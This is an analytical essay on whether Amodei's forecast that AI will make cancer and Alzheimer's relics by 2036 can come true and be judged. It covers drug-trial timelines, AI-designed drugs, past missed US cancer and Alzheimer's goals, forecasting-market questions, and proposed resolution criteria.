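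It also fails for prevention, unless the preventive works in people who were about to fall ill. A preventive also has to be safe for a very large number of healthy people, and a strong effect does not shorten the safety testing. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. This estimate comes from a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of people tested. At that risk, 10,000 people could be seriously harmed if 10 million took the drug. After a trial with 200 participants and no serious side effects, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 67.

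Amodei put more emphasis on regulation in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He predicted "many instances of interventions that work really well out of the blue" and asked regulators not to be excessively sceptical of them. He and Teslo also want better surrogate endpoints. AI could help find these, but researchers can only confirm that a surrogate predicts survival by following patients until some of them die. A new surrogate for a slow disease would therefore arrive too late to save much time before 2036.

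### Counting back from 2036

The two sides' assumptions lead to very different deadlines for starting human trials. The table gives the latest start for two outcomes. The first is approval of a drug by 10 November 2036, which satisfies only the weak reading of the forecast, that a cure exists. The second is wide use throughout 2036, which a large fall in deaths requires. The table allows two years between approval and wide use, which is quick, but HIV drugs cut American deaths from HIV by 62% in two years.

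| Time from first patient to approval | Latest start for approval by November 2036 | Latest start for wide use throughout 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 years (average, 2011–2020) | May 2026 | Mid-2023 |
| 7 years of testing plus 10 months of review | January 2029 | March 2026 |
| 3 years (fastest cancer drugs) | November 2033 | January 2031 |
| 1 year (2024 essay) | November 2035 | January 2033 |

A judge who uses the figures for 2035 should move the dates in the last column one year earlier.

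If human testing takes seven years, a drug could still enter trials in 2028 and win approval before the deadline, so *MIT Technology Review*'s "impossible" is too strong for the weak reading. At that pace, it is right for the stronger reading unless the decisive drugs were already in trials by March 2026. If trials take one year, as the essay assumes, those drugs could enter them as late as January 2033. But the essay also predicts a few tries, and if researchers need three in a row, the first has to begin by January 2031. A single attempt at the pace of the fastest cancer drugs would have to begin by the same date.

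The deadlines for Alzheimer's are earlier still if people have to start a preventive years before symptoms.

These dates make trial registries the earliest useful place to look. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. US law does not require companies to register Phase 1 trials, but most researchers do so anyway because leading medical journals require registration before the first patient joins as a condition of publishing the results. An entry normally gives the start date, the planned number of participants, the main outcome to be measured and the expected completion date.

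A trial's planned size is especially informative because researchers base it on the effect they expect. A company that plans to enrol 2,000 people with lung cancer and compare their survival probably hopes to extend it by a few months. If it plans to enrol 200, it either expects a very large benefit or is running a small early study, and the trial's phase and main measure usually show which.

Anyone judging the forecast also has to allow for failed trials. If beating cancer took 20 decisive drugs and the success rate stayed at 5.3%, about 380 candidates would have to enter trials. If AI raised the rate to 50%, 40 would be enough. Finding many promising candidates in a trial registry would therefore prove little, though finding none in early 2031 would count heavily against the forecast.

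### Where AI-designed drugs stand

No AI-designed cancer or Alzheimer's drug has come close to the effect needed for the forecast to come true. As of August 2026, no drug that its maker called AI-discovered had reached the market for any disease, according to Transformer.

The most advanced well-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. In September 2026, Insilico announced that Phase 3 had begun (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Human tests began around the start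 of 2022, so the drug would take about eight years to go from first human test to approval. AI shortened the laboratory work, but the human trials are going at nearly the normal speed.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, works with Eli Lilly and Novartis and is pursuing difficult targets in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancer. According to Fortune (2026), it had no drug in human trials in January 2026. It raised $5 billion in November and still had no drug in trials in early December, according to Newsroom America's summary. If its first drug enters trials in mid-2027 and takes seven years and ten months to reach approval, it will be approved in the spring of 2035. That would be too late for wide use by 2036 but early enough to satisfy the weak reading of the forecast.

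A few cancer drugs come closer, depending on what counts as AI-designed. Relay Therapeutics used computer simulations of a moving protein to help design zovegalisib, and began testing it in a Phase 3 trial for advanced breast cancer in 2025. The trial's main measure is progression-free survival, so even a good result might not show that patients live longer. Transformer reports that machine learning also contributed to a Moderna cancer vaccine that made headlines in August 2026, but the vaccine's first human trial started in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. No AI-designed Alzheimer's drug is known to be in Phase 3.

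Success rates give a better idea of what AI has changed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase 1 trials 75% of the time over the latest three years, a much higher rate than similar drugs developed without AI. In Phase 2 they did no better than those drugs, and too few had finished Phase 3 to judge. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the same pattern in an earlier count of 75 AI-discovered molecules, where success rates were close to 90% in Phase 1 and about 40%, which is ordinary, in Phase 2.

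Both samples are small. The most likely explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at choosing their targets. Many of these drugs also act on targets that scientists already understood well, which makes Phase 1 easier to pass. Phase 2 matters more for the forecast. With the cancer success rates given earlier, raising Phase 1 success from 49% to 75% would increase a drug's overall chance of approval from 5.3% to 8.1%. Raising Phase 2 success from 25% to 75% instead would increase it to 16%.

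Drug companies disagree about how much AI is helping. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had assessed about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug (Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*). Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told *MIT Technology Review* that Pfizer uses AI "for everything" and hopes to double the number of drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Leiden's experience partly reflects older systems, and AI has improved very quickly. But any drug designed by newer systems still has to start at Phase 1, so trial results will lag several years behind what AI can do.

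### Which signs should change a forecast most

A sign should raise confidence in a forecast only to the extent that the sign is more likely to appear if the forecast will come true than if it won't. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 2% chance. A sign that is ten times as likely if the forecast will come true should raise that to about 17%, while one that is only 1.1 times as likely should raise it to 2.2%. The ranking below is a judgement of how the main signs compare on this test.

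1. Randomised trials in which a drug cuts deaths from a common cancer that has already spread by 80% or more, and the effect lasts for at least two years. No drug has done this for lung, colorectal or pancreatic cancer. One such result would be remarkable, and several by about 2032 would make the cancer forecast a serious possibility. The equivalent for Alzheimer's is a trial in which almost nobody on the drug develops symptoms.
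2. The absence of plausible candidates from trial registries in early 2031. This would come close to refuting the forecast, because by then even the essay's assumptions leave no time for a few tries.
3. Early trials in which nearly every patient has a complete and lasting remission, as with imatinib. These results would come years before the randomised ones. They deserve less weight because the trials are small, usually have no control group and can't rule out resistance later.
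4. A jump in Phase 2 success among AI-designed drugs, from roughly the usual rate to 70% or more. It would suggest that AI had begun to understand disease well enough to choose the right targets, though the drugs might still add only months of life.
5. A drug that goes from first patient to full approval in about a year, without a pandemic. It would answer the main objection to the deadline, but if the drug were for psoriasis, it would reveal little about whether anyone could cure cancer.
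6. The first approval of an AI-designed drug. If rentosertib succeeds, this will probably happen around 2030, and newspapers will make a great deal of it. It should change the forecast very little, because a drug for lung scarring that took eight years to test is about what Amodei's critics expect.
7. The yearly number of approvals, and the amount of money that investors put into AI drug companies. Both could double in a world where cancer death rates go on falling by 1.5% a year.

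## Earlier deadlines for beating cancer and Alzheimer's

The United States has set several deadlines for beating cancer since 1970, and one for Alzheimer's in 2012. It missed every goal in the table, though by very different margins.

| Set in | Goal | Measure and starting point | Deadline | Result | Official verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | "Conquest of cancer" | None | 1976 | Death rate still rising | None known |
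| 1985 | Halve the cancer death rate | Age-standardised death rate, from a projection or from 1980 | 2000 | Down about 4% from 1984 to 1999 | None known |
| 1996 | Halve the cancer death rate | Death rate, from 1990 | 2015 | Down 26% | Half achieved |
| 1998 | Cut new cancer cases by 25% | Incidence in cancer registries, from 1992 | 2015 | Down about 15% (estimate) | "Unlikely to meet goal" |
| 2003 | "Eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer | None | 2015 | Nearly 600,000 deaths in 2015 | None known |
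| 2012 | "Prevent and effectively treat" Alzheimer's | None | 2025 | Two drugs that slow it, none proven to prevent it | None known |

### A cure by 1976

In 1969 a group of campaigners took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer and suggesting he do so by the country's 200th birthday, in 1976. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) describes how a congressman known for cutting budgets then introduced a resolution that "the conquest of cancer is a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Both houses adopted it unanimously in 1970 with slight changes, and *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a report for Congress, confirms that they kept the date.

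Nobody defined "conquest", though a Senate panel had the narrower task of recommending how to find cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. Even that deadline didn't fit its supporters' reasoning. The senator behind the panel remembered experts promising to understand and cure cancer within a decade if they had a billion dollars a year, but the panel's proposed budget wouldn't reach a billion until 1976. Rettig complained that Congress sometimes acted "as if words had no meaning or no consequence", and noted that no scientist had publicly objected.

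The National Cancer Act of 1971 set no deadline for curing cancer, although people often say it promised a cure within five years. The text on the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* page gives the law's purpose as advancing "the national effort against cancer". Nixon asked Congress for a "cancer cure program", but in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971) he warned of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration".

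The National Cancer Institute (NCI) has described this history inconsistently. Its page on the Act mentions the 1970 resolution but leaves out the deadline. In the NCI's *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!*, published thirty years after the Act, an interviewer told the deputy director, Alan Rabson, that the goal in 1971 had been to cure cancer within five years, and asked why that hadn't happened. Rabson answered that doctors now cured more than half of all cancers. He then gave a different goal, saying "our goal now is to stabilize patients."

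The lack of a definition hardly mattered in 1976, because cancer was nowhere near conquered by any definition. The age-standardised cancer death rate among American men rose from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990, and among women it rose from 163 to 175 by 1991 (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010, *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*).

Officials could still report progress. In January 1975 the NCI's director, Frank Rauscher, published an upbeat account of the programme, which The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021) reprinted with comments by the cancer specialist Otis Brawley. Rauscher conceded that the death rate from breast cancer had not fallen significantly in 35 years. But he also reported that the lymph nodes were clear in about 75% of breast cancers found by a new screening programme, compared with 45% normally. Brawley objected that finding tumours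 early is only a proxy for preventing deaths. Two years after Rauscher's account, a pathologist reviewed 506 of the smallest abnormalities found by the screening and concluded that 66 were not cancer. Nearly all of those 66 women had already been treated, which at the time usually meant removal of the breast.

### Halving cancer deaths by 2000

The NCI's next goal, approved by its advisory board in 1985, was a "50 per cent reduction in the projected cancer mortality rate" by 2000, as reported in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*. The planners sensibly based it on an age-standardised death rate rather than the number of deaths.

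They were less careful about the baseline. A year later the NCI's new plan used a different one. DeVita, the institute's director, wrote in *The Next Fifteen Years* that the goal was to halve the death rate "from the 1980 level". The board had approved halving the rate that would be reached in 2000 if the rise in deaths continued. At the average pace of increase for 1962–1982, that rate would have been about 199 per 100,000, and half of that is 99. Half the 1980 level was about 92. A rate of 95 in 2000 would therefore have met the goal as the board approved it but missed the goal as DeVita described it.

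The plan also had targets for the steps along the way, all for 2000:

- adult smoking down from 34% to 15%
- obesity down from 20% to 5%
- yearly mammograms for 80% of women aged 40 to 70, up from 15%
- daily fat consumption down from 160 grams to 100

DeVita estimated that halving smoking by 1990 could cut the death rate by 15%, screening by 3%, wider use of existing treatments by 10–15%, and treatments already in sight by another 10%. If these cuts can be added together, they total 38–43%, so changes in diet presumably had to supply the rest, although researchers were still testing whether such changes prevented cancer.

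The intermediate targets were a good idea because they could show, years before the deadline, that the main goal was in trouble. Smoking, for example, was still above 22% in 2001. But the plan also depended on money. The Cancer Letter reported that the NCI would need about $2 billion a year by 1990, and its budget that year was $1.56 billion. Defenders of the plan could blame Congress for the failure, much as a defender of Amodei could say that powerful AI arrived late.

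The goal began to soften well before 2000. Peter Greenwald, who had helped draft it, said in 1989 that the country could still cut cancer deaths by a half or perhaps a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘War on Cancer’ Strategy Challenged by Critics*. DeVita, who had left the NCI the year before, complained that critics were too focused on "body counts", although the institute had promised to reduce deaths. In The Cancer Letter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* (1990), the institute's advisers pointed out that they only had data up to 1987. That was a fair point, but a similar delay in the data would have applied for most of the decade. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals* reports that the NCI also began considering whether to change the goals.

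The best-known critic was John Bailar, a statistician who had worked at the NCI. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, argued that the age-standardised death rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress, and showed that it had risen by 8.7% between 1962 and 1982. They also criticised another of the NCI's goals, a five-year survival rate of 50%, because counting harmless tumours could inflate the rate. Officials had told Congress that the country was about to reach 50%, but that figure covered only white patients and was a relative survival rate, which adjusts for deaths from other causes. Only 40% of those patients were alive after five years.

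Eleven years later, in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar and Heather Gornik reported that the cancer death rate had fallen by just 1% from 1991 to 1994. They called hopes for a large reduction by 2000 "clearly misplaced", in a passage quoted in UChicago Medicine's *News from the cancer front*. They were right, as the rate, standardised to the population of 2000, was 210 per 100,000 in 1984, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, and still about 201 in 1999.

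Meanwhile the government declared success on a much easier target. Healthy People 2000, a federal list of health objectives, aimed for a cancer death rate of 130 per 100,000. This figure is lower because the programme standardised to a younger population. The programme's midcourse review put the rate at 134 in 1992, slightly above the baseline, so the target required a cut of less than 3%. The country reached it in 1995, five years early. The NCI was the lead agency for these objectives too, so it could truthfully report that the nation had met its cancer mortality target for 2000 while the institute's own goal of halving the rate was failing.

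### The American Cancer Society's goals for 2015

In 1996 the American Cancer Society's board challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Halving the rate in 25 years, which is also the later Cancer Moonshot goal, required it to fall by 2.7% a year. The Cancer Letter (1996) reported the challenge in the same issue as studies showing that the death rate had begun to decline. The goal therefore started near the peak, and some of the later fall would probably have happened without it.

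The society then set a goal in 1998 of reducing incidence by 25% between 1992 and 2015. It also wanted to "measurably improve quality of life", in the words of the American Cancer Society's *2015 Organizational Outcomes*, but that goal had no number, so it wasn't really measurable.

The society checked its progress halfway. *A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (Sedjo, Byers and colleagues, 2007) used a federal network of cancer registries to follow incidence from 1992 to 2004. Incidence had fallen by about 0.6% a year, half the pace needed, as CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported. The society also expected to get only about halfway to its mortality goal. Both predictions were nearly right, so the society knew eight years early that it would probably miss its goals.

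In May 2016, Byers, Wender and colleagues published the final evaluation of the mortality goal, *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality*, in the society's own journal. They found that the US cancer death rate was 26% lower in 2015 than in 1990. The results by type of cancer come from the society's 2016 press release.

| Fall in death rate, 1990–2015 | Men | Women |
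|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 32% | 22% |
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colon and rectum | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| All other cancers | 13% | 17% |

Prostate cancer was the only type in the table to pass 50%. If the society had not said in advance that the goal covered all cancers combined, it could have used prostate cancer to claim at least partial success. The last row is the most discouraging, because it shows that 25 years of research had lowered the death rate by only about a seventh for cancers without a good screening test or an avoidable cause as important as smoking.

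The figures for 2015 did not exist yet, so the researchers extended the 2010–2014 trend by one year. No plausible error in doing so could have turned 26% into 50%. The choice of baseline didn't matter much either, since the American Cancer Society's *Progress Report* (2016) measured from 1991 and projected a fall of 26.5% by 2015. If the true result had been close to 50%, either the extrapolation or the baseline could have decided the verdict, and the society would have been judging a close call on a goal it had set itself.

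The society admitted that it had missed its goal, but wanted readers to see the result as a "glass half full" because the goal was "only one-half achieved". The 26% drop was about half of the 50% target, but describing it that way makes the country sound closer than it was. The death rate had fallen by an average of 1.2% a year, and at that pace it would take about 57 years to halve, not 25.

The *Progress Report* said cancer incidence had fallen 12.1% between 1992 and 2013, and projected a fall of 14.8% by 2015. These figures may overstate the progress, because the new PSA test had pushed recorded prostate cancer to a peak in 1992, so part of the fall was only the end of a surge in testing. Incidence among women had been stable since 1987.

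The evaluators thought the best goals lie between what will happen anyway and what is so unrealistic that it paralyses people. The society's next goal, announced in 2019, was a more modest 40% reduction in cancer mortality between 2015 and 2035 (American Cancer Society, 2019). It derived the figure by estimating how far mortality would fall if everyone's death rate followed the favourable trend among college graduates.

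This goal has almost the same deadline as Amodei's forecast. The death rate fell by about 10% from 2015 to 2023. To reach the target, it now has to fall by 3.3% a year, about two and a half times as fast as it did over those eight years. Meeting the target would bring the rate to roughly 95 per 100,000 in 2035, compared with about 7 after the 95% cut in Amodei's essay.

### "Suffering and death" by 2015

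On 11 February 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told the institute's advisory board that his goal was "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003)). The announcement surprised people because it came in the middle of his remarks. The NCI adopted the goal anyway and published an interview about its new "target date" (Miller's *2015* (2003)).

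Von Eschenbach meant the 2015 goal seriously. In June 2003 he told the board that "we do not believe that it's an unrealistic expectation", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). Two years later a senator asked him how to reach the goal by 2010, and the institute prepared an answer (von Eschenbach (2005), in *Director's Update*). CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, which defended the goal, admitted that it might seem "impractical, if not irrational and impossible".

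He narrowed the aim at UC Davis, explaining that "we are not saying that we will 'cure' or eliminate all cancer". The National Cancer Institute described it as preventing cancer where possible, destroying it early, and helping other patients "live with, rather than die from, the disease".

Under that explanation, the goal was no longer to end cancer but still to end deaths from it, so meeting it required zero deaths. "Suffering" had no measure at all. If deaths had fallen by 90%, people would have argued at length about whether the remaining patients were suffering and how much that mattered. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, so the goal was clearly missed however suffering was measured.

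The Nobel-winning biologist Paul Nurse had objected long before the deadline. In a passage quoted by The Cancer Letter, he wrote that "it is no good exaggerating what science can deliver", because scientists depend on the public's trust. Von Eschenbach left the NCI in 2006 to run the Food and Drug Administration. An announcement that the institute had dropped the goal is hard to find, as is any official assessment of it in 2015.

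### Alzheimer's by 2025

The first goal of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS)'s 2012 *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* was to "Prevent and Effectively Treat Alzheimer's Disease by 2025". The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, repeated the date when she launched the plan that May (HHS, 2012). A year later, the department added a timeline for meeting the goal, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *HHS releases 2013 update to the National Alzheimer's Plan* (2013).

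The goal had no number, baseline or data source. It did not specify how many people had to avoid the disease, or how well a treatment had to work to count as effective. A weaker version soon appeared in slides from the Mayo Clinic (2012), which gave the aim as effective treatment by 2025, with "delay onset, slow progression" in brackets.

By the end of 2025, doctors could prescribe lecanemab and donanemab, which slow decline modestly, but no trial had shown that any drug prevents Alzheimer's. The goal as worded required both prevention and effective treatment, so the country missed it. Under the Mayo Clinic's version, the country could claim to have slowed progression but not to have delayed onset. The Cochrane reviewers and their critics disagreed about whether the drugs count as effective treatment, and the goal set no threshold that would settle the question.

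### Which wordings allowed a verdict

A vague goal is easy to judge when the result is a complete failure. The goals of conquering cancer by 1976 and ending death from cancer by 2015 were badly worded, but they plainly failed. Only the Alzheimer's goal was hard to judge, because medicine had made some progress. Amodei's forecast may be hard to judge for the same reason, since partial progress by 2036 is much more likely than none.

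Healthy People 2010, a less famous federal list, had the most clearly worded target. It aimed to cut cancer deaths from 200.8 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 158.6 in 2010. HHS specified the population used for standardisation and named the national death statistics as its source, so anyone can check the result. The rate was still about 163 in 2013, according to the American Cancer Society's figures, so the country missed the target by at least three years.

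People reworded goals even when the goals included numbers. The NCI's goal for 2000 had a percentage and a good measure, but its baseline changed within about a year, and by 1989 one of its drafters was considering half the reduction. The American Cancer Society kept its goal fixed for nearly twenty years and then published the result. It may have helped that the goal belonged to an organisation rather than to one leader. DeVita left the NCI twelve years before his deadline, von Eschenbach nine years before his, and Sebelius left the health department eleven years before hers.

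### How much these failures count against Amodei

None of the six goals in the table was met. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 12%. This is only a rough starting point, since the goals overlap, come from one country, and are on the list because they were ambitious and famous. Adding easy targets, such as the one for 130 deaths per 100,000, would improve the record.

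Twelve per cent is also too high for a forecast this ambitious. To meet the American Cancer Society's goal, the cancer death rate had to fall by 2.7% a year, but it fell by 1.2%. The 95% reduction Amodei forecasts would require it to fall by 26% a year.

However, a goal differs from a forecast, because people often set goals to raise money or encourage effort and may not believe they will meet them. That excuses the American Cancer Society, which called its goals challenges. It is a weaker excuse for von Eschenbach and Greenwald, who both insisted that their goals were realistic, and it doesn't apply to Amodei, who said "will be". Like the NCI's directors, he was asking for money at the time.

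The best reason to discount the record is that none of these goals assumed research by advanced AI. If AI can do decades of biology in a few years, past progress by human researchers is a poor guide to the pace of future progress. But earlier optimists also had reasons to expect faster progress. Farber had the example of the moon landing, DeVita had molecular biology, and von Eschenbach spoke of an "exponential" growth in knowledge, as The Cancer Letter recalled when he left. DeVita was largely right about the science. He predicted in 1986 that doctors would choose treatments based on a tumour's molecular features, and they now do so routinely. But the death rate fell by only a few per cent before his deadline.

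## A set of criteria that could be applied in 2036

Forecasting websites have years of practice writing questions that somebody can settle later. Several of their questions cover cancer or Alzheimer's, and anyone drafting a criterion for Amodei's forecast can learn from the flaws in them.

### Questions forecasters have already asked

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, people trade shares in the answer, mostly with play money, and the price serves as a probability.

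Metaculus' *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down* is about a fall of 50% or more before 2051. The measure is good, but the headline gives no starting year. If the fall is measured from the 1991 peak, a rate only 24% below that of 2023 would be enough. Even if it is measured from today, the answer could be yes while Americans still got cancer as often as they do now. The answer could also be no if a perfect preventive arrived in 2049 but the death rate had not yet fallen far enough by the deadline.

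Manifold's *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2037?* has more detailed rules. In at least four of nine named countries, 95% of people diagnosed with cancer must be alive and in complete remission 18 months later. A treatment that put everyone into remission for two years would count as a cure even if most of them then relapsed and died. A large increase in screening might also count if it found enough harmless tumours.

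A real success could also fail the same criteria. If 90% of people of the same age without cancer survive five years, about 3% die within 18 months, so even a perfect cure would leave only about 97% of patients alive at that point. A drug that kept every tumour permanently in check would fail because the patients would still have cancer. Prevention that eliminated all but a few thousand of the deadliest cases could fail too, because most of the remaining patients would still die.

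The Alzheimer's questions have similar problems. Manifold's *Will Alzheimer's be cured by 2040?* requires an FDA-approved treatment that halts cognitive decline in at least 75% of cases, but it doesn't specify a period or a comparison group. In the main donanemab trial, 29% of patients on placebo had not declined after a year, and people treated before they have symptoms are much more likely to stay stable. A nearly useless drug could therefore reach 75% if doctors gave it early enough. A vaccine that prevented all future cases but did nothing for existing patients would probably not count.

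Manifold's *By 2035, will the FDA approve a drug* requires a drug that slows Alzheimer's by at least 50% "compared to the standard of care". A trader asked whether that meant older drugs that only treat symptoms, or antibodies such as lecanemab. Patients on lecanemab decline at 73% of the placebo rate, so a drug that halved their rate of decline would slow it by about 64% against placebo. A drug that slowed decline by 55% against placebo would therefore meet the criterion if the standard of care is the older drugs, but not if it is lecanemab. Either way, its patients would keep getting worse. The drug also has to be new, so donanemab might not count even if it turned out to halve the risk of symptoms in healthy people, because the FDA has already approved it.

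The clearest of the three Alzheimer's questions is Manifold's *Will we have a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that halts the progression*, which requires a 90% reduction in decline over 18 months on a recognised scale. In lecanemab's main trial, that would have meant losing 0.17 points instead of 1.66. But a drug approved just before the deadline could meet this criterion before many patients had received a dose, and a preventive might not meet it at all. A chance result could also meet it. In an early trial of trontinemab, decline was 9% slower than on placebo at one dose and 123% slower at the other, and the second figure would mean that patients improved. The groups had only 29 to 59 people each, so neither figure is reliable.

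Those trontinemab figures come from a comment under Manifold's *Will David Schneider-Joseph's bet about Beta Amyloids and Alzheimer's end up true*, the market whose criteria best guard against a lucky result. Schneider-Joseph, who thinks amyloid causes Alzheimer's, wrote that he would bet on an anti-amyloid therapy slowing decline by at least 75% within 12 years. The result must come from a randomised trial, on a main measure chosen in advance, and chance alone must produce a result that strong less than once in a thousand trials. He also said he would be proved wrong early if a trial cleared amyloid very well in people without symptoms but still made little progress towards 75%. Manifold's version omits that condition and runs until the deadline. Neither version tests whether medicine has beaten Alzheimer's, because a cure aimed at tau would not count.

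| Question | Site | Probability | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate down 50% before 2051 | Metaculus | 47% | 27 | June 2026 |
| Cancer cure before 2037 | Manifold | 23% | – | September 2025 |
| Alzheimer's halted in 75% of cases by 2040 | Manifold | 57% | 23 | June 2025 |
| Alzheimer's slowed by 50% by 2035 | Manifold | 50% | 6 | December 2025 |
| Alzheimer's slowed by 90% by 2035 | Manifold | 53% | 5 | July 2025 |
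| Amyloid drug that slows decline by 75% by 2037 | Manifold | 46% | 29 | December 2025 |

These probabilities deserve little weight. Traders thought a 90% slowing of Alzheimer's was slightly more likely than a 50% slowing by almost the same date, which makes no sense. They also gave a cancer cure a 16% chance before 2031 but only 11% before 2032. With five or six people trading, nobody has much reason to correct such mistakes.

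The Metaculus figure is a bit more useful. A 95% fall in the death rate by 2036 would also be a 50% fall before 2051, so anyone who accepts the 47% figure can't consistently give the cancer part of Amodei's forecast a higher chance, and should give it a far lower one. Metaculus forecasters also expected the cancer survival rate to pass 95% in August 2056, twenty years after his deadline, though only 20 people had answered and survival is a poor measure.

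By early December 2026, no forecasting question or public bet about the roadshow statement had attracted much attention. Accrue's *Richard Branman*, a page that tracks one user's markets, lists a Manifold question on whether "all diseases will be cured" by November 2034. The probability was 4% in June 2026, but that is a much stronger claim than Amodei's. The predictions of Amodei's best-known critics are not easy to test either. David Ricks of Eli Lilly, whose reply Marcus reproduced, expected progress to be "steady and incremental" but gave no number.

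### How good rules go wrong

Careful wording doesn't prevent every dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, collects cases in which people lost money on technicalities. In one, traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and he then wore something that met the technical definition but that most people would not call a suit. Criteria for deciding whether a disease is a "relic of the past" could lead to similar disputes, because the phrase is at least as vague as "suit".

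Another market, on how many people watched the Oscars, depended on figures published by a major news source. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher one the next day. The betting company Kalshi paid out on the first number. A market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on maps from a well-regarded institute. Hours before the deadline, somebody there altered a map to show the town as captured. The market paid out on the false map, and the institute later dismissed an employee. A criterion for 2036 should therefore specify final figures and name a second source in case the main one fails or disappears.

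Whoever is chosen to judge the forecast could also be unavailable by 2036. In November 2025, Manifold's *When will Alzheimers be cured* had ten traders and an expected answer of 2041, but its creator had stopped using the site and a moderator was asking the traders what "cured" should mean. An organisation is more likely than an individual to still be around in 2036. Metaculus, for example, could appoint a panel of three: a cancer statistician, a specialist in counting dementia cases and someone experienced at settling forecasts. None of them should own Anthropic shares or have taken a public position on the forecast, and they should publish the reasons for their decision.

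### Criteria for cancer

The 95% threshold in the table is Amodei's. All the other numbers are proposals, which people could reasonably change as long as they do it well before 2036.

| | Strict sense of "relic" | 2024 essay's standard | Effective treatments exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Age-standardised rates of new invasive cancers and of cancer deaths | The same | Death rate in randomised trials, among patients whose cancer has spread |
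| Threshold | Both down 99% (proposed) | Both down 95% (Amodei's) | Down 80% for at least two years, in cancers that cause three-quarters of US cancer deaths (proposed) |
| Baseline | 2026 (proposed) | 2026 (proposed) | Best treatment available in 2026 (proposed) |
| Place | World | United States, with separate verdicts for rich countries and the world | Approval in the United States or the European Union |
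| Data source | Estimates by the International Agency for Research on Cancer | Death certificates and federal cancer registry data | Published trial results and regulators' records |
| Judge | The panel | The panel | The panel |

The strict threshold is higher than 95% because a relic should be something most people never come across. Someone who knows 600 people of typical ages can now expect nearly four new cancer diagnoses among them each year. A 95% cut would reduce that to about one every five years, and a 99% cut to about one every 27 years.

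The weakest level also needs a demanding threshold. Doctors can already cure some cancers, including most testicular cancer, so "a cure for cancer exists" was arguably true before Amodei made his forecast. Covering three-quarters of cancer deaths would probably take excellent treatments for more than a dozen types of cancer. If every patient received them, cancer deaths would eventually fall by very roughly 60% (0.75 × 0.8).

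The natural baseline is 2026, the year of the statement, which makes the test ten years long if it ends with 2036. Counting all of 2036 gives Amodei seven weeks beyond his deadline, a small concession. If the death rate fell by the same percentage each year and was down 95% in 2036, it would have been down 93% in 2035. 2020 would be a bad baseline because the pandemic disrupted diagnosis, and in 2024 the National Cancer Institute was still recommending that researchers leave 2020 out.

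Statisticians should also recalculate the 2026 rates with the latest population estimates before comparing them with those for 2036. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported that deaths among Americans aged 85 and over rose by 1% in 2025 while the death rate in that group fell by 8%, so the estimated number of people that old must have grown by about 9% in one year. Some of that growth is real ageing, but much of it probably comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates the population. Such a change could hide several years of ordinary progress against cancer, or give the appearance of progress that didn't happen, though it could hardly affect a 95% fall.

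### Criteria for Alzheimer's

Amodei gave no number for Alzheimer's, so the thresholds here are proposals. A case at the first two levels is a person with both symptoms and a blood test that indicates Alzheimer's.

| | Strict sense of "relic" | 2024 essay's standard | Effective treatments exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of people at each age who have the disease | New cases at each age | Results of a randomised trial |
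| Threshold | Down 99% | Down 90% | Risk of developing symptoms cut by 80% over at least two years, or decline slowed by 90% over at least 18 months |
| Baseline | 2026 | Average of 2024–2026 | Placebo, or the best treatment available in 2026 |
| Place | World | United States and Europe | Approval in the United States or the European Union |
| Data source | Surveys that examine a sample of people in every region | Cohorts that examine every member, with stored blood samples | Published trial results and regulators' records |
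| Judge | The panel | The panel | The panel |

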